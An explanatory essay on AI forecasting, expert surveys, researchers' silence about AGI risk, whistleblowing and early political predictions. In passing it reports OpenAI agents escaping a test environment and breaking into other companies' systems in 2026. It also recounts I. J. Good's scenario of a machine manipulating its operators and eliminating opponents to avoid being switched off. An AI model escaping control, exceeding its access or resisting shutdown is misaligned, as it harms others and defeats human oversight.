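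Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over completely. The most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs, the respondents' own line of work, with 91 mentions, ahead of science and health care. Yet programming was one of the first professions that AI changed. People may overestimate how hard their own job is for a machine because they know its difficulties. If so, AI researchers are badly placed to forecast the automation of AI research, the step that matters most to an intelligence explosion.

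This is partly what happened to the AAAI panel of 2009, whose members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. Horvitz and Selman gave no dates or probabilities in their report, so nobody can strictly judge the panel right or wrong. Neither event had occurred by late 2026. But Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and its guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. This is the beginning of the feedback loop that the panel doubted, though it is far from proof that the loop will keep accelerating. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as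 one of the most severe and urgent risks, although interviewees at universities were more doubtful about explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

Researchers have also overestimated progress. Good guessed 1978 for his intelligence explosion, and de Garis expected far too much of computer memory. Even in Grace's surveys, the predicted dates for 11 of 32 tasks moved later between 2022 and 2023. The record suggests that researchers can usually predict what machines will do next year and can sometimes identify important abilities long before they arrive, but cannot predict the order in which those abilities will arrive.

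### What the machines will do to society

Forecasting social effects requires getting the technology roughly right and then predicting how governments, companies and voters will respond to it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* shows how uncertainty about the technology makes the response harder to predict. Asked who will be able to develop frontier AI (the most capable systems of the time) in 2035, 46 per cent of the experts expected only a few actors, and 54 per cent expected dozens of states and other groups. Hardly anyone chose an answer in between. The experts probably disagree about whether the best models will still need enormous amounts of computing power. Advice on arms control depends on this technical question, which experts on international politics cannot resolve.

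Estimates of the chance of extinction are even harder to use. The median in Grace's surveys stayed at 5 per cent while the expected date moved thirteen years earlier. Anyone who thinks the danger depends on having enough time to prepare should have become more worried, but the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent. Perhaps many people write "5 per cent" when they consider something unlikely but do not want to dismiss it.

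The wording of a question also affects the estimates. In 2023, one group of respondents gave a median chance of 5 per cent that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group gave a median chance of 10 per cent that this will happen *because people are unable to control advanced AI*. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Naming a mechanism evidently made the disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether they had seen examples of other improbable events. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey frames its question about extinction.

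O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* because they suspected that a few powerful voices were dominating the public debate with extreme promises and threats. They asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", to which no answer was suggested, and sorted the responses by hand. In a Responsible AI UK article titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the same team answered, "our survey suggests not." This result conflicts less than it appears to with a survey that asks how likely extinction is. A person can think extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still name misinformation as her greatest worry, because she expects to see it every day. O'Donovan's team also said that the value of the responses did not lie in their power to predict.

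Researchers have been better at naming kinds of trouble than at giving them probabilities. In a 2023 survey by Grace's team, 82 per cent of respondents thought that some AI systems in 2043 would probably find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. OpenAI's systems did so in 2026 when they escaped from a test environment. The respondents had foreseen this behaviour, but Grace's team had chosen the year, so nobody can tell from the answers when respondents expected it to begin.

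### What researchers wrote when a conference required it

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, began requiring every paper to include an impact statement anticipating the work's possible good and bad effects on society. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), reviewers could not reject a paper for its statement alone, but they could flag ethical problems. The organisers sent 13 otherwise promising papers to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

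Most broader impact statements ran to about a hundred words. In a small survey of 50 researchers, most had spent less than two hours on theirs, and respondents tended to see the task as a burden. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a random sample of 300 statements and grouped the consequences they described into themes. The most common theme was efficiency, which appeared in 30 per cent of the statements and often meant only that a program would run faster. Bias or fairness came up in 24 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent and the environment in 10 per cent. Only 19 of the 300 mentioned effects on employment or work, and 18 mentioned the media, chiefly fake news. The paper's list of impact types does not include loss of control over AI.

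Some authors wrote that their work had no foreseeable consequences, using the exact wording the organisers had suggested for such cases. Others listed benefits and ended with a short caveat. One group noted that its method, like any other of its kind, might have military uses.

The task was partly to blame for how little AI researchers foresaw, because asking each author about her own contribution is a poor way to find out where a field is going. A paper that makes one algorithm slightly faster has no detectable effect on employment; the effect comes from thousands of such papers together. One team wrote that its method improved on existing ones without introducing a radical new capability, and so was unlikely to help anybody misuse the technology. That may have been true of the paper, but it would have been equally true of most of the roughly 1,900 papers at the conference, which together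 did a good deal to make today's AI possible.

Researchers could foresee more when a single paper introduced something new. OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3 at the same conference and warned that people might use such models for misinformation, phishing and cheating on essays. All three happened within a few years. OpenAI's researchers had a working system they could try out.

*AI Ethics Statements* (2021), by Carolyn Ashurst and others, collects all 1,898 statements, with details such as the authors' subject and country, so that people can study how engagement with the task varied. It concludes that such rules need clear guidance and the right incentives. Later rules have mostly required less. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist, which includes a question on whether the authors have discussed harm to society. The International Conference on Machine Learning began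 to require a statement in 2024, but researchers can comply without anticipating anything, by using a sentence the conference provides to the effect that their work may have many social consequences, none of which they feel they must highlight.

### How early people need to start

Poor forecasts can still be good enough to act on, because a government that wants to prepare for AGI needs to know only whether it has enough time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 10 years, a 50 per cent chance of arriving in 30 years and a 30 per cent chance of arriving in 100 years. Preparation, which might include research, laws, a treaty and trained inspectors, takes 15 years. Clear evidence that AGI is coming appears five years before it arrives. The government fails if it is not ready when AGI arrives.

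- **If it starts now**, it is ready in year 15. It fails only if AGI arrives in year 10, a chance of 20 per cent.
- **If it starts in 20 years**, it is ready in year 35. It fails if AGI arrives in year 10 or year 30, a chance of 70 per cent.
- **If it waits for clear evidence**, it starts in year 5, 25 or 95 and finishes in year 20, 40 or 110. It is ten years late every time.

Waiting for clear evidence fails because it leaves five years for preparation that takes fifteen, whatever the chances attached to the three dates. Even someone who is 90 per cent sure that AGI is a century away should expect a government that waits to be late. People who argue over the date are arguing about how much a government gains by starting now instead of in 20 years. If the chances were 2, 8 and 90 per cent, starting now would fail in 2 per cent of cases and starting in 20 years would fail in 10 per cent. A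 reasonable person might decide that this difference does not justify decades of effort.

The preparation time matters more than the date. With the original chances, the risk of failure changes as follows.

| Years needed to prepare | Start now | Start in 20 years | Wait for clear evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 15 | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| 40 | 70% | 70% | 100% |

If preparation takes five years, waiting for evidence is as safe as starting now, and the government spends nothing on a false alarm. If it takes forty years, starting now is no better than starting in twenty, because either way the government will be ready only for the latest of the three dates. The argument for starting now is strongest if preparation takes somewhere between five and forty years.

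There may also be less than five years of clear warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters gave 8 per cent. If progress were three times as fast, a sign that would have given five years of warning would give only twenty months. People may also disagree about whether the evidence is clear, as they did when the head of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived.

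Governments have already planned around a forecast that they later abandoned. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI labour shocks* quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as saying that when the EU negotiated its current seven-year budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050." By the time she made this remark, she expected it to happen the following year.

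In one respect, the example is unfair to people who would rather wait. It assumes that a plan made today will suit the machine that eventually arrives, which Collingridge doubted. Suppose instead that a plan made now might be wrong, while a plan begun in 20 years is certain to be right because people will know more by then. With the original numbers, starting now produces a plan in time in 80 per cent of cases, and starting later does so in 30 per cent. Starting now is still better if the early plan has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of being right, since 0.375 × 80 = 30. A plan based on de Garis's nanotechnology would probably not have met that threshold. A plan to train inspectors and measure what new systems can do might meet it, because it does not depend on how the machines work.

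A government can also divide the work. Suppose that ten of the fifteen years go into work useful for almost any kind of AGI, such as building a competent agency and negotiating the outline of a treaty, and the last five go into detailed rules. If the government does the general work now and leaves the detailed rules until the evidence is clear, it finishes just in time for AGI in year 30 and fails only if AGI arrives in year 10. The risk of failure is 20 per cent, the same as for doing everything now, but the people who write the rules will know something about the technology they are regulating.

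## Why many researchers kept quiet, and what changed

Governments can prepare for AGI only if someone tells them it may be coming, and for most of the field's history few AI researchers did. Russell thought many of his colleagues were in denial. He compared them to a bus driver carrying all of humanity who admits he is heading for a cliff but promises the bus will run out of petrol first.

The comparison to a driver heading for a cliff assumes that researchers can see the danger. A researcher who expects AGI to cause a disaster and says nothing has a lot to explain, but one who sincerely believes that AGI is impossible or harmless isn't hiding anything. Outsiders can't tell from a researcher's silence which of these views they hold.

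### How to tell the explanations apart

People have explained the silence in at least six ways, and each leads one to expect different behaviour.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Embarrassment over earlier failed promises | Researchers avoid bold hopes as much as bold fears, and talk more freely once machines improve |
| Fear of losing funds or inviting regulation | They talk freely about benefits but not dangers, and worry more in private than in public |
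| Belief that ethics is someone else's job | They agree that consequences matter but spend little time on them |
| Career and financial interest | They speak up after leaving, retiring or selling their shares |
| Contracts that restrict speech | They speak up soon after an employer releases them |
| Sincere disbelief | They are as calm in confidential surveys as in public, and change their minds when the evidence changes |

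Researchers' accounts of why they stayed silent are weak evidence. Someone bound by a secret contract cannot mention it, and someone protecting her salary would rather say she kept quiet out of doubt, and perhaps even believe it. Better evidence comes from what people say when speaking carries little risk, as in a confidential survey, and from what they do when an obstacle to speaking disappears.

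### Old embarrassments

AI researchers had good reason to be wary of predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's main science funder that AI had failed to deliver on its promises, and most British universities lost their funding for AI research. A similar collapse followed the commercial boom of the 1980s. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), these "AI winters" gave the field a bad reputation, and academics responded by favoring rigorous results over predictions about the future.

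Embarrassment explains why a professor in 2005 would avoid talking about superintelligence, but not why the 2009 AAAI panel wanted scientists to reassure the public. Horvitz's worry about premature anxiety fits the second explanation better, though he stated it openly. Embarrassment can also hardly have silenced the staff of companies that advertised AGI as their goal.

Embarrassment was probably not the main obstacle, because AI's success should have removed it, and some researchers still don't seem to act on what they believe about the technology. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* reports that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure machines won't soon do. Some of them expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, yet "otherwise seem to live their lives as before."

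### Important, but somebody else's job

For a paper at the 2023 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Kimberly Do, Rock Yuren Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers from different areas of computer science about whether and how they considered the unintended consequences of their own work. Nearly all of them thought it was important to do this, but few did it regularly. The main obstacles were that they had no set procedure for it and that universities reward fast progress and publications.

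Twenty people are too few to represent a profession, and the interviews were about the side effects of ordinary research, not AGI. But the finding means that researchers' silence can be explained without a conspiracy. A doctoral student with a paper due in three weeks might leave out the consequences for humanity without being afraid of anyone. The finding also fits the response when NeurIPS required impact statements, on which most authors spent less than two hours.

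A larger survey of machine learning researchers, carried out in 2019 and published in 2021, found more concern than their public behaviour suggested. The 524 respondents overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to other military work, such as logistics. A strong majority wanted the field to give AI safety research more priority and its institutions to review papers for possible harms before publication. These answers predate ChatGPT by three years. They do not clearly show hidden alarm about AGI, because "safety" also covers everyday faults, such as a driverless car misreading a road sign.

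The respondents also placed high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest. A researcher who wants a conference to review papers and an international body to steer the technology may sincerely worry about the dangers and still think that dealing with them is not her job. But conferences rely on researchers to review papers, so if most of her colleagues feel the same way, nobody will be available to do it.

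### How many simply did not believe it

A survey of AI researchers led by University College London suggests that many had no frightening opinion to hide. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 per cent of the 4,260 respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 per cent thought the two were about equal, and only 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that extinction did not dominate the worries respondents named. The team collected the answers in summer 2024, before companies released the models trained to reason at length that changed many people's expectations.

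But someone can think AI will probably turn out well and still think it might turn out terribly. In Grace's 2023 survey, 68 per cent of respondents considered good outcomes from human-level machines more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of all respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most of those who gave such answers never said anything of the kind in public, and disbelief in the risk is not a good explanation for their silence.

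Some researchers may have regarded their own estimates as guesses they could not defend. Because the answers to Grace's questions depended so much on the wording, this would be a good reason not to give a newspaper an estimate. It is a weaker reason for saying nothing, since a researcher can still tell the public that neither she nor her colleagues know.

The researchers most worried about AGI tend to work in different places from the ones who fill in most surveys. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that staff at the leading companies worry more about automating their own job than any other. Many university researchers have never worked on anything close to that. A single explanation for the silence of "AI researchers" is therefore likely to be wrong about one group or the other. Disbelief is a better explanation for researchers at universities than for those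 at the companies.

### Careers, money and the pleasure of the work

Geoffrey Hinton gave another reason in 2015, which critics seldom list. He had told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. With a *New Yorker* reporter standing nearby, Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

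When Hinton left Google eight years later, he said that the company had behaved responsibly. His wish to speak freely seems to support the idea that employment keeps people quiet. But he had also just changed his mind about the technology, as Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, and no longer thought that general AI was decades away. He was 75, famous and free to retire, so his case is little evidence of what a 27-year-old with a mortgage would do.

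AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, which can bind employees in a way that salaries do not. The shares "vest," or become the employee's own, gradually over several years, and someone who leaves early loses the rest. They also gain value when the company does well, so an employee who frightens customers or provokes a ban makes herself and her friends at the company poorer.

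### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later started the AI Futures Project, refused, and believed at the time that this would cost his family about 85 per cent of its wealth.

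Sam Altman wrote that he was embarrassed, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms and released most of them from their promise not to criticise it.

On 4 June thirteen people published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

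1. Companies should not make anyone promise to keep quiet about risks, or retaliate by withholding money that a critic has already earned.
2. They should let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They should allow current and former staff to criticise them in public, provided that trade secrets stay secret.
4. They should not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

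The first three commitments are hard to object to. The fourth lets an employee decide that the other channels have failed, and an employee who is wrong about that could publish something that helps a rival or a terrorist. The letter partly addressed this objection by accepting that staff should first use a proper anonymous channel, once one existed. A company that dislikes the fourth commitment can therefore make it nearly irrelevant by honouring the second, which is to provide such a channel.

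The episode is the best available test of the contract explanation, because OpenAI stopped enforcing its exit agreements on a known date. Some former staff spoke publicly less than two weeks later, so the contracts had evidently mattered. But all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two who had left, and they cannot have been afraid of agreements the company no longer enforced. Perhaps they feared losing their jobs, or struggling to find another in a small, close-knit industry. OpenAI's contracts also cannot explain why professors in Toronto or Edinburgh kept quiet.

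### What changed in the summer of 2026

Two years later the same company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a warning under his own name. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, said that companies might be close to automating AI research and that there was "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories, who included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientist of Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow progress at the frontier of AI.

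OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into other companies' systems, which made the subject harder to avoid that month. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as calling the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally." He later said that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. An OpenAI researcher who repeated this in August was agreeing with her chief executive, which was much safer than contradicting him.

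The statement was also easy to sign because it asked the government for tools that would make a slowdown possible, rather than for a slowdown itself, and did not mention extinction. Some of the personal comments published with it were blunter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that no company would leave by itself. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had moved to another company, wanted the laboratories to start designing a way to slow down without waiting for the government.

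### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of work on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. He had spent most of that time at OpenAI and at most a few months at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," whereas Anthropic staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). So he thought that OpenAI staff were quiet because they had not grasped the danger, and Anthropic staff because they had found a reason to carry on.

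He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Professors in 2005 had also held back out of embarrassment, though they worried about sounding like salesmen rather than cranks.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied within hours that Coxon was correct, which gave weight to what was otherwise one former employee's report of private conversations. Besides giving his estimate of the chance of extinction, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving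 systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the only current employee of any company to sign the 2024 letter by name, said the chance of extinction was at least 10 per cent, which he called "ridiculously high."

Marks's remark about seniority, if it is accurate, counts against one version of the financial explanation, that money stopped people from seeing the danger. Senior staff own the most shares, so they would then be the least worried. Money may still stop them from leaving. Coxon, however, left two months before his first shares would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival and that many colleagues would too. He probably meant it, but the trade was hypothetical, and Hubinger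 and Marks kept both their jobs and their shares.

### Why they had waited

Many readers asked what Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) asked of the staff who had agreed with Coxon: "what took you all so long?"

Some of them could fairly say that they had not waited. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Jan Leike had complained about safety when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma had warned that the world was in peril when he resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. Gizmodo notes that Coxon admitted he was revealing no secret. The change was in the size of the audience. By Lichtenberg's figures, Leike's post had about 6 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days.

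This answer is only partly satisfactory. Researchers had for years exchanged estimates of the chance of doom on specialist forums, and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes how millions of people were alarmed to learn of this in September. Publishing estimates for colleagues to read does not fulfil a duty to tell the public. The July statement did address the public, but it did not make clear that some of the people who build AI think it may kill everyone.

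The researchers who really had kept quiet may have done so partly because each was waiting for the others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the mechanism in 1978. Suppose that ten engineers at a company are all privately frightened, but differ in how many others must speak up before they will. Anna will speak even if nobody else has, Ben if one other person has, Carla if two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Once Anna speaks, Ben does too, then Carla, and soon all ten have spoken.

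If Ben is slightly more cautious and needs two people to go first, Anna speaks and nobody follows. Outsiders conclude that the company has one eccentric and nine contented employees. Yet the employees have the same fears as those in the first company, and only Ben is less willing to speak.

The economist Timur Kuran used the same idea to explain why revolutions surprise even their participants. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) describes what happened in September as a "preference cascade", a name it borrows from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. If that is right, the earlier silence was poor evidence that staff were calm, and a small change in circumstances may have been enough to prevent Sharma's isolation in February.

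Lichtenberg's less flattering explanation is an information cascade, in which people stop relying on their own judgement and copy what they see others do, so a crowd can form around a belief that few of its members held beforehand. He also thinks the public was ready for bad news about AI. People already annoyed with an industry are quicker to believe that it is dangerous, and opposition to data centres had grown into a majority that spring. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found 77 per cent of respondents worried about rising electricity prices.

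The two kinds of cascade differ in when the belief begins. Some AI researchers were plainly afraid before Coxon's thread. Grace's respondents gave their alarming estimates confidentially in 2023, and Gao and others wrote their comments in July 2026. The preference cascade therefore better explains the researchers' behaviour. Lichtenberg's explanation is more plausible for the hundred million people who read the thread. As he says, neither mechanism affects whether the warning is true.

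### What the companies answered

Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). According to paddo, Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three news organisations.

The executives were more forthcoming. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki had written that racing forward at all costs seemed absurd to anyone who took the stakes seriously, and he favoured binding rules as well as voluntary restraint. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, permanently, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). This is a real concession, because outsiders with that access could contradict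 the companies.

Pacing, as Amodei's essay describes it, is also much less than Coxon wanted, since Coxon had written that safety might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. paddo quotes the essay as saying that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress," and concludes that the two men agree about the danger and disagree about who should be in control. On the Tuesday Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* says competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, because an executive can fully believe a warning and still expect his company to lose if no other company acts on it too.

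Whatever the executives' motives, their agreement made it safer for their staff to speak publicly, since an employee risks little by repeating what her chief executive has said on CNN. From mid-September onwards, speaking up therefore showed less courage than before, and those who kept quiet were probably more likely to disagree.

### The November survey

Two months later, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. He took this as a sign that unease had spread well beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

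The figure does not show that researchers have changed their minds since 2024, when only 9 per cent of those in the University College London survey thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, because the two questions are different. A person can expect AI to do far more good than harm and still want it to arrive more slowly. To measure a change of mind, someone would have to put the same question to the same sort of researchers before and after the summer of 2026.

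"Slowing or stopping" also groups together people who may disagree widely. One might want companies to spend an extra three months testing each model, while another might want them to end their training runs permanently. Etzioni combined different answers in the same way in 2016, with the opposite effect. As with every survey of this kind, the result also depends on whom the organisers invited and who replied. Researchers frightened by the summer's events had more reason than others to answer questions about slowing down.

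### What the law protects

The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal. An engineer who thinks her company's next model may escape human control usually can't point to a statute, as a nurse can when she reports that her hospital is falsifying records.

California has since filled part of this gap. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from punishing certain employees who report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this and does not have to show that anyone broke a law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

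The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Coxon, a pretraining researcher who posted on X, would have met neither condition. Hubinger's job may well qualify, but he also posted on X.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill in May 2025. It covers contractors, protects reports to Congress and regulators about substantial dangers to public safety, and prevents companies from making people sign these rights away. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can protect people who go public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, but only if they are reporting a breach of the law.

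The law has changed most for researchers who report concerns to the authorities, but the duty to discuss also includes telling the public. A researcher who wants to warn the public that her employer's legal work could end in catastrophe still depends largely on her employer's tolerance, as Hubinger and Marks did in September.

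## How the debate was expected to reshape politics

People who called for a public debate about intelligent machines also predicted how the debate would affect politics, mostly before any government had a policy on AGI. They disagreed about who would object to the machines and whether objecting would achieve anything.

### Worried intellectuals and ridiculed Luddites

In a 1951 talk for BBC radio, Alan Turing assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and predicted great opposition to building them. Some would be religious, unless people had grown much more tolerant since Galileo's time. The rest would come from "intellectuals who were afraid of being put out of a job." Turing thought the intellectuals were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the blogger lukeprog's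 (2012) timeline of early arguments, quotes Turing's next claim, that the machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control.

Turing asked whose livelihoods the machines would threaten, which is a sensible way to predict who will object. But he expected people to object only on religious and economic grounds, not because the machines might take control, which most people would now consider the better reason.

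I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, expected the machines to take part in politics themselves. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) wanted somebody to start an association to deal with the dangers, and hoped people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he explained why a power switch would not be enough. The machine could recommend choosing older men to operate it, who would not worry about losing their jobs, and paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

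Officials could reasonably agree to each of the early steps. By the time opponents had a grievance that would make people protest, everyone able to switch the machine off would owe their job to it. If Good was right, people would have to organise before the machine existed. The AAAI panel met 29 years after his deadline.

Good was more hopeful about relations between states. In 1962 he imagined that the first two such machines might be American and Russian. They would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government, but did not explain why either government would let its machine make that decision.

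### De Garis's road to war

Hugo de Garis made the most detailed forecast. In the 2008 version of *The Artilect War*, de Garis described how a consumer industry would lead to a world war in the second half of the century:

1. Brain science and engineering merge, and companies sell household robots and other products with artificial brains. The products get smarter every year, and the industry becomes the largest in the world.
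2. People start to ask whether the robots will overtake them, whether anyone should set an upper limit on machine intelligence, and what will happen to humanity as "the Number 2 species." The debate spreads from technical people to the general public.
3. As the gap in intelligence narrows, political parties form. Cosmists want to build artilects, Terrans want to prevent it, and Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.
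4. Alarm turns to panic. Assassins kill the heads of brain-building companies, and saboteurs burn robot factories.
5. The Terrans decide to strike before the artilects and Cyborgs become too powerful to defeat. They seize the world government that de Garis expected to exist by mid-century and begin a purge meant to kill millions.
6. The Cosmists have read the Terrans' arguments and armed themselves. They strike back, and the war kills billions.

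The early steps are plausible, since people do worry about products they see improving. The move from the fourth step to the fifth is the least plausible. Many movements have included assassins and arsonists, but very few of those movements have seized a government, let alone a world government.

The forecast also depends on a long period in which everyone can see near-human machines but nobody has yet built an artilect. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected no such period. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) thought that critics who denied machines could think would have "good press" for some time. Then automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. But the decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, and it might transform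 the world within a month or two, which is too little time for a movement to found a party, arm itself and plan a coup.

De Garis got his death toll by extending a graph of past wars to the late twenty-first century. He put the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million dead, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million. On his figures, the toll of the largest war grew fifty- to a hundredfold in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945. At the same rate, it would reach 2.5 to 10 billion in 2075, and the higher figure is more than the number of people now alive. Three wars are a poor basis for a trend, and the trend had already failed by the time he wrote, because no war in the 63 years since 1945 had killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

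He compared the coming dispute with the one between capitalism and communism. In his view, the question "Who should own capital?" had dominated world politics for two centuries and led to the Cold War, and the question of whether to build artilects would replace it. The comparison explains why he expected a technical issue to produce rival ideologies. It gives less support to his prediction of a war, since the Cold War's two main powers had enough weapons to destroy each other but never fought directly.

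Most democracies also settled the question of capital by compromise, with some public industries, some private ones and much argument about taxes. People could compromise on the artilect question too. The upper limit on machine intelligence that de Garis himself mentioned is one such compromise, though it would be unstable if a small change to a permitted machine could take it past the limit.

### What each camp would say

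De Garis gave the Cosmists two kinds of argument. The first is that artilects are worth building. People live for about eighty years in a universe that is billions of years old and has a trillion trillion stars, and artilects could travel through it and understand it. Building them would also satisfy the religious impulses of people who regard the old religions as superstition. The second is that nobody could stop the work, because curiosity is part of human nature, the industry would be enormous, and no army could let a rival get ahead. This second kind of argument might be true even if artilects were a terrible idea.

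The Terrans mainly argue that artilects might come to see people as pests and wipe them out. Engineers would have to evolve such complex machines instead of designing them, so nobody could predict what they would do. Terrans would also be horrified to see their own children turn into something alien, and they would call the Cosmists supremely selfish for risking other people's lives against their will.

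The charge of selfishness is the Terrans' strongest argument, because it would hold even if the chance of disaster were fairly small. But de Garis had them move almost directly from that charge to extermination, on the grounds that killing a few million Cosmists is better than losing billions of people. He did this even though a government can usually stop a group of engineers by cutting their funding or arresting them. In 1990 he had considered a gentler solution, sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build artilects at their own risk, though he thought some Terran politicians would fear that the artilects might come back.

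De Garis added the Cyborgs as a separate camp later. In 2001 he wrote of two groups, and his book-length draft from that year has a chapter on each but none on Cyborgs. By 2008 some Cyborgs were arguing that there would be nothing to fight about if everyone became an artilect. In de Garis's account, however, Cyborgs make matters worse, because Terrans see little difference between an artilect and a person with a vastly enhanced brain. As Terrans see more Cyborgs in daily life, the first strike comes closer.

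### The audience votes

De Garis thought the votes at the end of his talks supported his forecast. They split roughly evenly on whether to build artilects despite the risk of extermination, and he concluded that this would make the war "all the more divisive and bitter."

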